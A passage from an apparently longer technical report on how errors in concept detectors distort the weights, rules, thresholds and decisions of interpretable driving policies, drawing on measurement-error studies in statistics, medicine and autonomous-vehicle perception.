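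The same thing happens with yes-or-no concepts. Suppose the pedestrian policy also uses the concept "zebra crossing", and a crossing appears in 140 of the 200 frames with a pedestrian and 80 of the 800 without. The driver brakes only for pedestrians. If the policy reads crossings perfectly and the pedestrian detector's errors don't depend on them, the linear head still gives the crossing a weight of 0.32, and the pedestrian report 0.54. In *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2020) simulated a medical version, in which a treatment has a true effect of 1 and doctors choose it partly because of a yes-or-no condition that the records sometimes get wrong. The records had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, better than the pedestrian detector. Adjusting for the recorded condition still gave average estimates between 0.66 and 1.32,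 depending on how common the condition was and whether it made treatment more or less likely.

Not every correlated concept gains weight. Nab and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes antidepressants after looking at the recorded use of another drug, without knowing what the patient really takes. Adjusting for the record is then enough, because the record is what influenced the choice. Similarly, a car might have a dashboard warning that lights up whenever the detector reports a pedestrian and also when the driver tests it at random. The warning correlates with pedestrians but adds no information about them beyond the detector's report, so a head would give it no false weight. A zebra crossing does add information, so it gains weight.

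Abel shows that a concept can gain weight even when it is uncorrelated with the cause, through an intermediary correlated with both. Suppose C₁ is the number of pedestrians nearby, C₂ is how hard the car ahead is braking and C₃ is the density of traffic. C₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with each other. The driver responds only to pedestrians, and only the pedestrian score is noisy, again with a reliability of 0.7. The formula gives weights of 0.51 for pedestrians, 0.46 for the car ahead and −0.28 for traffic. The negative weight helps the head predict the driver's braking, because a car braking in dense traffic is weaker evidence of a pedestrian than a car braking on an empty road. But the weight is easily misread as showing that dense traffic made the driver less inclined to brake, when the driver responded only to pedestrians.

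Economists have argued over a real case of this kind. One theory of investment holds that how much a company invests should depend on q, the ratio of its market value to the replacement cost of its capital, and that cash flow should make no further difference. Studies have repeatedly found that it does. Abel attributes this finding to error in q combined with a positive correlation between q and cash flow. The theory could also be wrong, and economists can't tell from the regression weights which explanation is right.

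### When a weight changes sign

The two-concept formula also shows when a weight changes sign. Because w is always below 1, the badly measured concept's weight keeps its sign. The well-measured concept's weight becomes β₂ + wρβ₁, which changes sign if wρβ₁ has the opposite sign to β₂ and a larger magnitude.

Suppose C₂ is the amount of railing between the pavement and the road. Cities put up railings where there are many pedestrians, so the correlation is positive. Drivers brake a little less when there is a railing, so the true weight is negative, say −0.2. With the other numbers as before, the fitted weight is −0.2 + 0.24, or +0.04. Railings now appear to be a reason to brake. The railing detector is perfectly accurate, so an engineer who checked it would find nothing wrong.

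*The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports simulations that fit this rule. When the exposure and the noisy variable were positively correlated and pushed the outcome in the same direction, error in the noisy variable exaggerated the estimated effect of the exposure, even though the exposure was measured without error. The same happened when both the correlation and one of the effects were reversed. In the remaining combinations, the error shifts the estimated effect towards zero, and a large enough shift reverses its sign.

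Klepper, Kamlet and Frank (1993) found that, in two studies of air pollution and health, the conclusions about pollution were more sensitive to measurement error in the study with the more accurate pollution measurements. Their explanation is that the sign of one variable's weight depends mostly on errors in the other variables. In a policy, the accuracy of the "railing" detector is therefore poor evidence about the sign of the railing weight, much worse than the accuracy of the pedestrian detector.

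If several concepts are noisy at once, any of the weights can change sign. Abel cites a standard econometrics textbook which concludes that in such cases "there is very little that can be said". That is about right for someone who has only the weights, but someone who knows the error variances and the correlations can calculate the effect with the matrix formula. The bird classifiers of Park and colleagues, where irrelevant concepts gained weight as label noise rose, are probably a messier example, because that noise also corrupted the detector's training.

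### Trees and rules

A linear head can split weight between a cause and its proxy, but a tree or a short list of rules often has to use one or the other, and detector errors can determine which.

Suppose a policy should act exactly when C₁ is present, which is half of all cases. The detector for C₁ is 80% accurate whether C₁ is present or absent. A second concept, C₂, agrees with C₁ 85% of the time and is detected without error. Given C₁, the detector's errors are independent of whether C₂ agrees with C₁. When the two inputs conflict, either the detector is wrong and C₂ agrees with C₁ (probability 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17), or the detector is right and C₂ disagrees with C₁ (probability 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12). C₂ is more likely to be right whenever they conflict, so the best rule is "act if C₂", which ignores the C₁ detector. This rule is right 85% of the time, but it leaves out the concept that determines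 the right action.

Improving the C₁ detector from 84% to 86% changes the best rule to "act if C₁". The stated reason changes completely, although the world, the task and the demonstrator stay the same and accuracy rises by one percentage point. A linear head's weights on C₁ and C₂ change only slightly, from 0.45 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.45. Near the point where the best rule switches, a tree trained on a limited sample may pick either concept by chance.

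The example depends on C₁ being present in about half the cases. Outside the range from 41% to 59%, the best rule needs both concepts. The driving policy, with pedestrians in 20% of frames, shows what can happen there. These are the frames from the zebra crossing example:

| Detector's report | Crossing | Frames with a pedestrian | Frames without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 126 | 8 |
| Present | No | 54 | 72 |
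| Absent | Yes | 14 | 72 |
| Absent | No | 6 | 648 |

If both kinds of mistake count the same, the head should brake only in the top row, where most frames contain a pedestrian. The best rule is therefore "brake if a pedestrian is present and there is a crossing", even though the driver who supplied the data never looked at crossings. This rule makes 82 mistakes per thousand frames, compared with 100 for "brake if a pedestrian is present", but it fails to brake for 74 of the 200 pedestrians instead of 20.

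The best rule also changes when a missed pedestrian is penalised more heavily than a needless stop. If the penalty for a miss is more than 1.3 times as large, the best rule is "brake if a pedestrian is present". Above 5.1 times, it is "brake if a pedestrian is present or there is a crossing", and above 108 times it is "always brake". With a perfect detector, "brake if a pedestrian is present" would be the best rule at all of these penalties. An "and" or "or" in a learned rule can therefore come from the detector's error rates and the penalty rather than from the behaviour the policy learned from.

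Errors also move thresholds. Suppose the driver brakes whenever a pedestrian is closer than 20 metres, and that distances follow a bell curve with an average of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 15. If the policy's distance estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the threshold that best reproduces the driver's actions is 16.7 metres. If the standard deviation of the error is 10 metres, the best threshold is 6.7. The threshold falls because many more pedestrians are far away than close, so an estimate of 18 metres more often comes from a pedestrian beyond 20 metres than from one within it. Someone who took the printed rule, "brake if closer than 6.7 metres", as a description of the driver would wrongly think the driver was reckless.

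Measurement error can also mislead a head that fits a smooth curve, because it can hide the shape of a relationship. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) gives a simulated example in which the data follow a clear curve that is no longer visible once the input is noisy. In the driving example, noise would turn the driver's sharp cut-off at 20 metres into a gradual slope.

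### More data, more false findings

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that a larger training set makes false weights more likely, rather than averaging the errors out. The paper uses simulated data and formulas for the error rate to work out how often a standard test concludes that one variable has an effect beyond another when it has none.

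Their opening example uses ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which rise together because both depend on the heat. In 120 simulated days, the correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was still 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, the test wrongly found an effect of ice cream sales on deaths.

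The following rates come from their formulas. Each is the chance of a false finding when both variables have the reliability shown. The test should keep that chance at 5%.

| Cases | True correlations | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The correlations get weaker down the table, which alone would make false findings rarer, but the growth in sample size outweighs this effect. More data reduces the random scatter around a fitted weight without changing the value it converges to. When that value is 0.24 instead of 0, a larger sample makes the test more likely to reject 0. In the zebra crossing example, the false weight of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.07 with 100 independent frames and 0.02 with 1,000. Nab and colleagues found the same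 pattern in one of their scenarios. With 100 patients, 78% of the 95% confidence intervals from a common weighting method contained the true effect, and with 1,000 patients only 3% did.

Westfall and Yarkoni found that moderate reliability, roughly between 0.3 and 0.7, produces the most false findings. A very noisy measurement makes all effects too faint to detect, and a very good one leaves little weight to shift. The pedestrian detector is 90% accurate, but its reliability, the share of variance its reports have in common with the true concept, depends on prevalence. It is 0.53 at 20% prevalence, which is within that range, and 0.12 at 2%, which is below it.

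Two noisy measurements of the same thing can both come out as significant, as though they were separate causes. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 300 cases, the chance of this is more than 65%. Data from 604 adults who had filled in two personality questionnaires showed the same effect. Three of the traits are supposed to be identical in the two questionnaires, but ordinary regression found many behaviours that both versions seemed to predict independently. A model that allowed for measurement error found almost none. Long concept lists can lead to the same mistake, because a list with both "pedestrian present" and "person near the road" will probably produce two weights and two apparent reasons.

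These results are about significance tests, which most policies are trained without, but estimating the effect instead doesn't avoid the problem. In one of the paper's calculations, the true partial correlation was 0.01, but the estimates averaged 0.22.

### The belief that errors only weaken effects

Many researchers consider measurement error conservative, in that it may hide a real effect but won't create a false one. Yu and colleagues quote an economics paper's claim that random error in the inputs gives "a conservative lower bound to any estimated causal impacts". The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* also says that non-differential error in an exposure biases the estimate towards zero, but adds "with some exceptions".

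The belief is correct for the one-concept case, but most of what policies do falls under the exceptions. Van Smeden and colleagues list differential error, error in a correlated variable, error in several variables at once, and interactions between variables. Even with a single concept and non-differential error, it can fail if the concept has more than two values. Suppose a driver brakes for pedestrians who are near, but not for those at a middle distance or far away. If the detector labels 20 of 100 near pedestrians as "middle", and correctly labels 100 who are at a middle distance, the driver brakes in 17% of the frames marked "middle", so a middle distance wrongly looks like a reason to brake.

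They add that the rule holds only on average over many repetitions of a study. A single noisy data set can overstate an effect by chance, and people who report only significant results will pick out the overstatements.

The ice cream example contradicts the belief with invented data, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues provide a real case. They took 448,000 comments from news sites. Human annotators had recorded whether each comment was toxic and whether it disclosed someone's racial or ethnic identity. The researchers then had Perspective label the same comments for toxicity, and it agreed with the annotators' majority 92% of the time. But it was more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed an identity, with a correlation of 0.12 between error and disclosure.

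They ran two regressions, each once with the human labels and once with Perspective's. The first predicted identity disclosure from toxicity and the number of likes a comment had received. With the human labels, likes were directly related to disclosure, but with Perspective's, a researcher could conclude that toxicity fully explained the link. The second predicted toxicity from likes and disclosure. It showed no detectable direct effect of likes with the human labels and a small negative one with Perspective's. In both regressions, Perspective's errors made the result for likes misleading, even though likes came from a simple count and had almost no correlation with those errors (0.007).

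The spurious effect was small, and a sample of 448,000 can make very small effects detectable. The human labels are majority votes, so they may contain errors too. Even so, the results don't support the belief that error simply weakens effects, because it weakened only one of the two. The regression that predicts toxicity has errors in its outcome, so it most closely resembles a policy trained on actions labelled by another classifier.

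The distortions were larger in their simulations, where the true weight is known. A classifier with 72% accuracy and non-differential errors gave a weight that had the right sign but was much too small. Another classifier, with 74% accuracy, missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms when the outcome was high, and it gave a weight with the wrong sign. A correction that modelled how the errors depended on the outcome recovered the true weight in both cases.

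## When detector errors make the decisions worse

The 16.7-metre threshold learned from noisy distance estimates misdescribed a driver who brakes at 20 metres, but it reproduced the driver's actions better than a 20-metre threshold would have. Whether detector errors have damaged a rule therefore depends on whether the rule is meant to describe how the driver decides or to reproduce what the driver does.

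### Two targets

Let ℓ(a, c) be the cost of action a when the true concept is c. One target is the best action given the detector's report w:

d(w) = the action a with the smallest E[ℓ(a, C) | W = w].

The other is the rule one would want if one knew the true concept:

r(c) = the action a with the smallest ℓ(a, c).

The rule r depends only on the costs, and people usually mean this rule when they ask what a policy values. The rule d also depends on the detector and the prevalence, and a car should follow it when it has only this detector to rely on.

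Suppose braking carries a penalty of 1, whether or not a pedestrian is there, and a collision carries a penalty of 10. The car collides if it drives on in a frame with a pedestrian. (Realistic penalties would be far more unequal, and real frames aren't separate decisions.) Since 1 is less than 10, r is "brake if there is a pedestrian". For d, the expected penalty for driving on is 10 times the chance of a pedestrian, so the car should brake when that chance exceeds 0.1.

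At 20% prevalence, the chance of a pedestrian is 0.69 after "present" and 0.03 after "absent", so the car should brake after "present" and drive on after "absent". At 1% prevalence, 1,000 frames include 10 with a pedestrian. The detector finds 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so its PPV is 9/108, or 0.083. That is below the 0.1 threshold for braking, so the best policy is to drive on after either report, even though the designer values pedestrians' safety as much as before.

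| Policy | Cost per 1,000 frames, 20% prevalence | Cost per 1,000 frames, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if the detector reports "present" | 460 | 118 |
| Never brake | 2,000 | 100 |
| Always brake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Brake if a pedestrian is really there | 200 | 10 |

On the quiet road, "never brake" is correct as d but not as r. An overseer who took it for a statement of values would conclude that the designer didn't care about pedestrians. The opposite misreading would be possible if a collision were 1,000 times as bad as braking. The best policy on the same road would then be to brake in every frame, because one "absent" report in 892 is a miss. The detector affects the best policy there only if a collision is between 12 and 892 times as bad as braking.

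### Which training serves which target

A sequential head learns d if it is trained on these costs and on detector outputs from the road where the car will drive. An independent head learns r, and using r with this detector on the quiet road gives a cost of 118 per thousand frames instead of 100. Joint training also optimizes toward d, though the detector may drift.

Improving the detector reverses the ranking. Suppose engineers install a perfect detector on the quiet road without refitting either head. The independent head's cost falls from 118 to 10. The sequential head still never brakes, so its cost stays at 100 until they refit it.

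Medical prediction models show a milder form of this. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from one measurement, and varied how noisy the measurement was when they fitted the model and when they used it. They checked the predictions with the calibration slope, which is 1 if the predictions are about right, below 1 if they are too extreme and above 1 if they are not extreme enough. The c-statistic is another name for the AUC. This report adds the closest training arrangement.

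| Measurements at fitting and in use | Closest arrangement | c-statistic at fitting and in use | Calibration slope in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More precise, then noisier | Independent | 0.75, then 0.66 | 0.4 |
| Equally noisy | Sequential | 0.70, then 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Noisier, then more precise | Sequential, with a later upgrade | 0.66, then 0.75 | 3.1 |

In the last row, the more precise measurements did improve the ranking of cases, but the model's predictions improved less than they could have. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, fell from 0.230 to 0.220, while models fitted to the more precise measurements from the start scored 0.204.

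A designer can also separate the losses from the detector's accuracy by having the head store only ℓ, defined on the true concept, and giving it the probability of a pedestrian instead of a label. Regression calibration is based on the same idea. On the quiet road, that probability is 0.083 after a "present" report, so the expected loss from driving on is 10 × 0.083 = 0.83. This is less than the loss of 1 from braking, so the head drives on. With a perfect detector, the probability after "present" is 1, and the same head brakes. Only the conversion from report to probability needs updating, and the head can still be read as a statement of values.

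### Better detectors that make a refitted policy worse

Refitting the head after an upgrade usually helps, but not always. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a driving system in which one model estimates depth from a pair of cameras and separate detectors use its output to find cars and pedestrians. A different training method reduced the depth model's error from 1.28 to 1.21 (in disparity, the shift of a point between the two images). The team then retrained the detectors on the improved model's output. Average precision, a summary score out of 100, fell from 34.4 to 27.6 for one pedestrian detector and barely changed for another, from 43.0 to 43.1. Both car detectors got about one point worse.

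The new depth model was better at short range but worse at long range. Most cars are far away, so the car detectors lost information they needed. The drop in pedestrian detection is harder to explain, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where depth had improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians had harmed training. When they trained only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new depth model raised the first detector's score from 30.5 to 34.2.

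They trace such failures to three sources: the new output may lack information that the old one had, the downstream model may be too simple to use the new output, or it may have too little data to learn how. A readable head can fail in any of these ways, but it is especially prone to the second because people deliberately keep it simple.

Leakage produces the first kind. The pedestrian detector that gives false alarms at red lights leads to better decisions than a perfect pedestrian detector. Refitting the head after switching to the perfect detector wouldn't help, because the false alarms were the head's only information about red lights. Adding "red light" to the list of concepts would fix this and let the policy match this driver in every frame.

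### Treatment rules based on mismeasured patients

Doctors also choose actions from imperfect measurements. Spicker and Wallace (2019), in *Measurement Error and Precision Medicine*, examined treatment rules learned from such data. In the simplest version, A is 1 if the patient gets the treatment, X is the patient's true condition and Y is the outcome, with higher values better:

E[Y | A, X] = f(X) + A(ψ₀ + ψ₁X).

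f(X) is how the patient would do without the treatment, and the bracket is the treatment's effect. The best rule is to treat if ψ₀ + ψ₁X > 0, so only the two ψ values matter for the decision. For a series of decisions, the model has one bracket per stage, and the analyst works backwards from the last stage. The data contain noisy readings instead of X. Spicker and Wallace corrected for this by replacing the readings with the expected true value, estimated from repeated readings of each patient.

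In one set of simulations, both ψ values were 1, so the right rule was to treat patients whose true value was above −1. The analysis used the average of two noisy readings, with a reliability of 0.89. Without correction for this noise, the first-stage estimates were 1.01 and 0.89, which put the threshold at −1.14. With correction, they were 1.01 and 1.00, which put it at −1.01.

The uncorrected threshold is almost exactly right for noisy readings, though it is wrong for true values. The expected true value is 0.89 times the reading, so if treatment is warranted above a true value of −1, a doctor who has only the reading should treat when it is above −1/0.89, or about −1.12. The uncorrected analysis found d, and the corrected analysis found r.

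This explains the results of another simulation, in which Spicker and Wallace learned rules from 1,000 patients and applied them to 5,000 new ones. The corrected and uncorrected rules performed comparably when the new patients arrived one at a time with noisy readings. The paper reports "dramatic gains" from correction in the share of new patients who got their best treatment when their true values were available. The comparable performance depends on the new readings being as noisy as the old ones, so correction is still useful if anyone plans to improve the measurements later or wants to interpret the rule as medical knowledge.

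They also reanalysed a trial of depression treatments in which both a clinician and the patient had scored the symptoms. Earlier analyses had treated the clinician's score as exact. The reanalysis covered 283 patients and two rounds of treatment, and compared treatments that included an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, with treatments that didn't. The table shows how much each patient characteristic changed the benefit of an SSRI, with 95% confidence intervals.

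| Symptom score used | Patient preferred to switch drugs (round one) | Recent rate of change in symptoms (round two) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's | 2.99 (0.90 to 5.43) | 0.94 (−0.82 to 2.70) |
| Patient's own | 2.76 (−0.20 to 5.83) | 2.74 (0.30 to 5.14) |
| Both, corrected for error | 2.72 (−0.19 to 5.82) | 1.82 (−2.79 to 4.83) |

The patient's preference appears to be the reason to choose an SSRI when the analysis uses the clinician's score, but the recent trend in symptoms appears to be the reason when it uses the patient's own score. After correction, neither is statistically significant. However, the estimate for preference only fell from 2.99 to 2.72, and it lost significance mostly because the interval widened. Spicker and Wallace acknowledge that the added uncertainty may explain the change. The trial is therefore good evidence that a stated reason can depend on which measurement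 the analyst uses, but weak evidence that preference doesn't matter.

### Which errors change the decision

Some errors shrink the weights of a treatment rule without changing any decision. Wallace, in *Right Treatment, Right Patient, Right Time, Wrong Data?*, considers patients with glaucoma, an eye disease linked to high pressure in the eye, and a rule that adds a second eye drop if the pressure exceeds some threshold. If the records are sometimes wrong about who took the second drop, the estimates of ψ₀ and ψ₁ both shrink by the attenuation factor, PPV + NPV − 1, where the predictive values now describe the treatment records. Multiplying both by the same positive factor doesn't change the pressure X at which ψ₀ + ψ₁X crosses zero, so the threshold and the decisions stay the same. An error in the pressure reading shrinks only ψ₁, so it moves the threshold.

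This result requires the predictive values to be the same for all patients, which is a demanding condition. If doctors give the second drop mostly to patients with high pressure, a record of "drop added" is more likely to be correct for those patients, even if clerks make mistakes at the same rate for all patients. The two ψ values then no longer shrink by the same factor.

Even a correct rule gives wrong decisions when applied to noisy readings. The University of Waterloo's interactive app *Mistreatment Probabilities* simulates how often this happens. Under the rule "treat above 15", for example, a patient with a true pressure of 14 and a reading of 16 gets an unnecessary drop. If true pressures follow a bell curve around 15 with a standard deviation of 4, and readings add an error with a standard deviation of 2, about 15% of patients get the wrong decision. Most of them are close to the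 threshold. If the benefit of the drop reaches zero at 15, a wrong decision does these patients little harm. Yes-or-no concepts lack this protection, because every missed pedestrian carries the full penalty of 10.

### Learning from drivers who saw more than the detector

Spicker and Wallace assume that doctors chose treatments using the same noisy readings that the analyst has. Drivers choose their actions by looking at the street, not at the detector's outputs. This difference is harmless for a head that imitates the driver's actions, but not for one that learns from a log of what happened after each action.

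Suppose drivers brake in 95% of frames with a pedestrian and 5% of frames without one. When a pedestrian is present, a near miss follows in 20% of frames if the driver brakes and 80% if not. Near misses never happen without a pedestrian. Pedestrians appear in 20% of frames, and the detector has its usual accuracy. The following figures compare the near-miss rates in the log with the rates that would result if the car always or never braked.

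| Detector's report | Logged, driver braked | Logged, driver drove on | Car always brakes | Car never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20% | 8% | 14% | 55% |
| Absent | 7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

In the log, near misses are more common when drivers braked than when they drove on, whether or not the detector reported a pedestrian. This is because drivers braked when they saw pedestrians, including some that the detector had missed, while the frames in which they drove on were mostly empty. A policy that learned from these averages would never brake, even though braking prevents three quarters of near misses.

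Liu and Ghassami (2026), in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error*, prove that such a log can fail to determine an action's effect. They construct two hypothetical worlds in which the concept, report, action and outcome are each yes-or-no. The detector is right 80% of the time in the first world and 90% in the second, and the other probabilities differ so that both worlds produce exactly the same log. Among cases reported as "present", 58% of treated cases and 50% of untreated ones have good outcomes, an apparent benefit of 8 percentage points. The true effect of treating these cases is −10 points in the first world and +3 points in the second, so even with unlimited logs an analyst couldn't tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

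If the analyst knows the detector's error rates, Liu and Ghassami show how to recover the effect. Let M be the table of probabilities P(W | C), p the share of each report overall, pₐ its share among cases that got action a, and mₐ the average outcome after action a for each report. The average outcome if every case with a given report got action a is

μₐ = B(p) B(pₐ)⁻¹ mₐ, where B(p) = diag(p)⁻¹ M diag(M⁻¹p).

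B(p) is the table of probabilities that the concept is present or absent given each report. In the example with 80% accuracy, the calculation for the treated cases is as follows.

1. Among treated cases, 68% have the report "present". With 20% errors in both directions, the true share with the concept must be (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60, or 80%.
2. By Bayes' theorem, the concept is then really there in 94% of treated cases marked "present" and 50% of those marked "absent".
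3. The good-outcome rates in these two groups are 58% and 40%. Solving two equations gives a rate of 60% when the concept is there and 20% when it isn't.
4. Among all cases marked "present", treated or not, 80% have the concept. If all of them got the treatment, 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or 52%, would do well.

The same steps give 62% for the untreated cases, which yields the effect of −10 points. Repeating the calculation with other detector accuracies shows that the effect changes sign at about 86%. The analyst therefore has to know the detector's accuracy to within a few percentage points to determine the sign of the effect.

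The formula also needs conditions that driving data may not meet. The detector's errors must be non-differential. Both actions must occur whether or not the concept is present, so a driver who always brakes for pedestrians provides no evidence about what happens when the driver doesn't brake for one. The people who made the logged decisions must not have acted on anything else that affects the outcome. If they also responded to red lights and the log doesn't record the lights, knowing the pedestrian detector's error rates isn't enough.

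### Bounds when nobody knows the error rates

Liu and Ghassami bound the average effect when the detector's error rates are unknown. The unknown quantity is the average outcome that cases given one action would have had under the other. Under their assumptions, it lies between the lowest and highest average outcomes logged for the other action, with one average computed for each value the detector can report.

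One of those assumptions, that a certain "bridge function" is not negative, is stronger than it looks. For a yes-or-no concept, it means that the action can't depend too strongly on the true concept relative to the detector's accuracy. The 80% world in the paper's own proof violates this assumption. The bounds there run from +2 to +20 points, while the true effect is −10. The paper also gives looser bounds under a different condition, which this world satisfies. Those run from −21 to +48 points, a range that includes the true effect but doesn't settle whether to treat.

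Careful drivers violate the stronger assumption too, because their braking depends heavily on whether a pedestrian is there. In the near-miss example, the bounds would imply that at most 8% of the frames in which drivers braked would have led to a near miss if they had driven on, but the true figure is 66%. The tighter bounds are therefore least reliable for careful drivers, whose logs a designer would most like to use.

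Their other approach starts from a prior belief about the detector's accuracy and calculates a range of plausible effects for each case. It recommends treatment only if nearly all of that range is above zero. The prior matters however large the log is, because in their model the data don't determine the accuracy.

In simulations with a five-level concept and logs of 1,000 to 4,000 cases, the corrected rule did about as well as the naive rule, which compares logged averages, when the measurement error was small. When the error was large, the corrected rule often did better with 4,000 cases and a moderate standard of evidence. It did noticeably worse with smaller logs or a stricter standard, because it withholds treatment whenever the evidence is unclear. A rule that used the noisy measurement only to calculate bounds, and not as an input, was more stable and often matched or beat the naive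 rule when the error was large.

If the effects were known perfectly, using the measurement could never make the decisions worse. The disadvantage comes from using a default when the sign of an effect is unclear. Withholding treatment is a reasonable default in medicine, but the cautious default in driving would be to brake, so the simulation results may not carry over.

### Better measurement or more data

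On the quiet road with 1% prevalence, the best policy costs 100 per thousand frames, and no amount of extra training data can reduce that. Raising the detector's specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 would reduce it to 29. Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, works out this trade-off for a policymaker who decides whom to treat and can use a noisy measure of some hidden trait. The loss is the shortfall from the best rule based on the true trait. In the worst case, it is at most

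- K√(v/n) + σ for a rule that ignores the noisy measure, and
- K√(v′/n) + Lρ for a rule that uses it.

The sample size is n, and v and v′ measure how complicated the allowed rules are; v′ is larger because its rules have an extra input. σ is the variation in treatment effects that the other recorded features leave unexplained, ρ is the typical error of the noisy measure, and K and L are constants. Only the terms with n shrink as the sample grows. Matching lower bounds show that in the worst case some loss proportional to σ or ρ remains even with infinite data. The measure is worth using if the hidden trait matters enough to outweigh both the noise and the added complexity.

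Opocher applies this to a randomised trial with 1,345 owners of small businesses in India, a third of whom received a cash grant of about $100. Groups of owners had ranked one another's prospects, and the average ranking serves as a noisy measure of business skill. Adding it to a rule based on age and education raised average profits by 3%. It also reduced the chance that the rule would do worse than giving no grants from 22% to 14%. The gain in profits grew as more rankings were averaged, from $52 with one ranker per owner to $94 with two and $155 with four. It fell slightly to $140 with five, but only 37 owners had that many.

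The calculation then sets a budget, with each owner in the sample costing $0.75 and each ranking $0.25. The best design used two rankers for budgets of $600 to $800 and four for budgets of $1,000 or more. At $600, paying for two rankers reduced the sample from 794 owners to 480, but profits were still 2% higher than with no rankings. These gains are modest and depend on the assumed prices. When a ranking cost more than an extra owner, two rankers were best at every budget.

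Two of the assumptions limit how far this result applies to concept detectors. Averaging repeated measurements removes random error but not a shared bias, so averaging ten frames of the same street in low sun may be little better than using one. The theory also requires errors to be unrelated to the true value of the trait, which rules out yes-or-no labels.

The braking penalties also determine which detector errors are worth fixing. At 20% prevalence, halving the misses lowers the total penalty by 90 per thousand frames, and halving the false alarms lowers it by 40. At 1% prevalence, halving the false alarms lowers it by about 31, but halving the misses doesn't lower it at all, because the PPV stays below 0.1 and the best policy still ignores the detector.

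## Errors over repeated decisions

In the examples so far, each frame is evaluated as a separate decision. On the road, the same pedestrian appears in many frames, and braking in one frame changes what the camera records in the next. Two detectors with the same sensitivity and specificity can therefore lead to very different numbers of collisions.

### How long a miss lasts

Suppose a pedestrian is in view for five frames, and one correct report is enough to stop the car in time. If the detector's misses are independent across frames, it misses the pedestrian in all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If whatever causes a miss lasts for all five frames, as low sun might, the probability is 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher.

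Most real misses probably fall between these extremes. A simple model lets the detector switch back and forth between detecting the pedestrian and missing them, with fixed chances of switching in each frame. If a miss lasts d frames on average, the chance of missing all five is

0.1 × (1 − 1/d)⁴.

At a sensitivity of 0.9, that is 0.006 when misses last two frames on average and 0.066 when they last ten.

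Persistence has the opposite effect on false alarms. Over five empty frames, a car that brakes after any "present" report has a 41% chance of braking needlessly if the errors are independent, but only a 10% chance if they fully persist. Taking the majority of the five reports would reduce both misses and false alarms to 0.9% if the errors are independent, but would leave both at 10% if they fully persist.

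In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used this switching model to test Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. They replaced its cameras and detectors with a program that hid other vehicles for random stretches of time. In one scenario, the car caught up with a slower vehicle and followed it to a red light. How long the misses lasted mattered much more than how often the system detected the vehicle, and detecting it more than about 75% of the time brought no further benefit. A vehicle ahead stays in view for a long time, so the 75% figure may not hold for a pedestrian who steps out suddenly.

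Driving conditions affect how errors cluster. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe enough, uses the example of a left turn across traffic. If the car gets an oncoming vehicle's position wrong for several frames in a row, it may misjudge the vehicle's speed and turn into its path. Rain or snow can cause such runs of errors, so the formula linking single-frame error rates to dangerous runs has to change with the weather.

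### From a confusion matrix to a whole drive

A confusion matrix records how often a detector gives each label for each true state, like the table of 1,000 frames for the pedestrian detector. Safety requirements, however, concern the whole car. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to use the confusion matrix of a car's detector to calculate the probability that the car meets such a requirement.

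In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells. Beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and the car must stop at cell 56 only if there is a pedestrian. At each step the detector outputs one of the three labels, and the car acts on that label as if it were correct. After "pedestrian" it follows a plan that ends in a stop at cell 56, after "object" it slows to a crawl, and after "empty" it speeds up. From one step to the next, its speed can change by at most one cell per step.

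The car's next state (its cell and speed) depends only on its current state and the label. The chance of moving from state s₁ to state s₂ is therefore

P(s₁ → s₂) = Σ C(y, x),

where x is what is really beside the road and C(y, x) is the chance of label y given x. The sum runs over all labels y that make the car move from s₁ to s₂. A program called a model checker then uses these chances to compute the probability that the whole drive meets the requirement.

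Their detector labels a pedestrian as a pedestrian with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 has just enough room to stop if it slows down at every step. To stop in time, it needs the detector to report "pedestrian" or "object" nine times in a row and then "pedestrian" at the last step. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, a misplaced decimal point.) A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only the last report matters, and it stops with probability 0.67.

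The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the detector instead gave the same label throughout the approach, the fast car would also stop with probability 0.67. Persistence helps here because a single "empty" report is enough to keep the fast car from stopping. It made a collision more likely in the five-frame example, where one correct report was enough to prevent it. An engineer who doesn't know how errors cluster therefore can't tell whether assuming independence underestimates or overestimates the risk.

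### What memory can and can't fix

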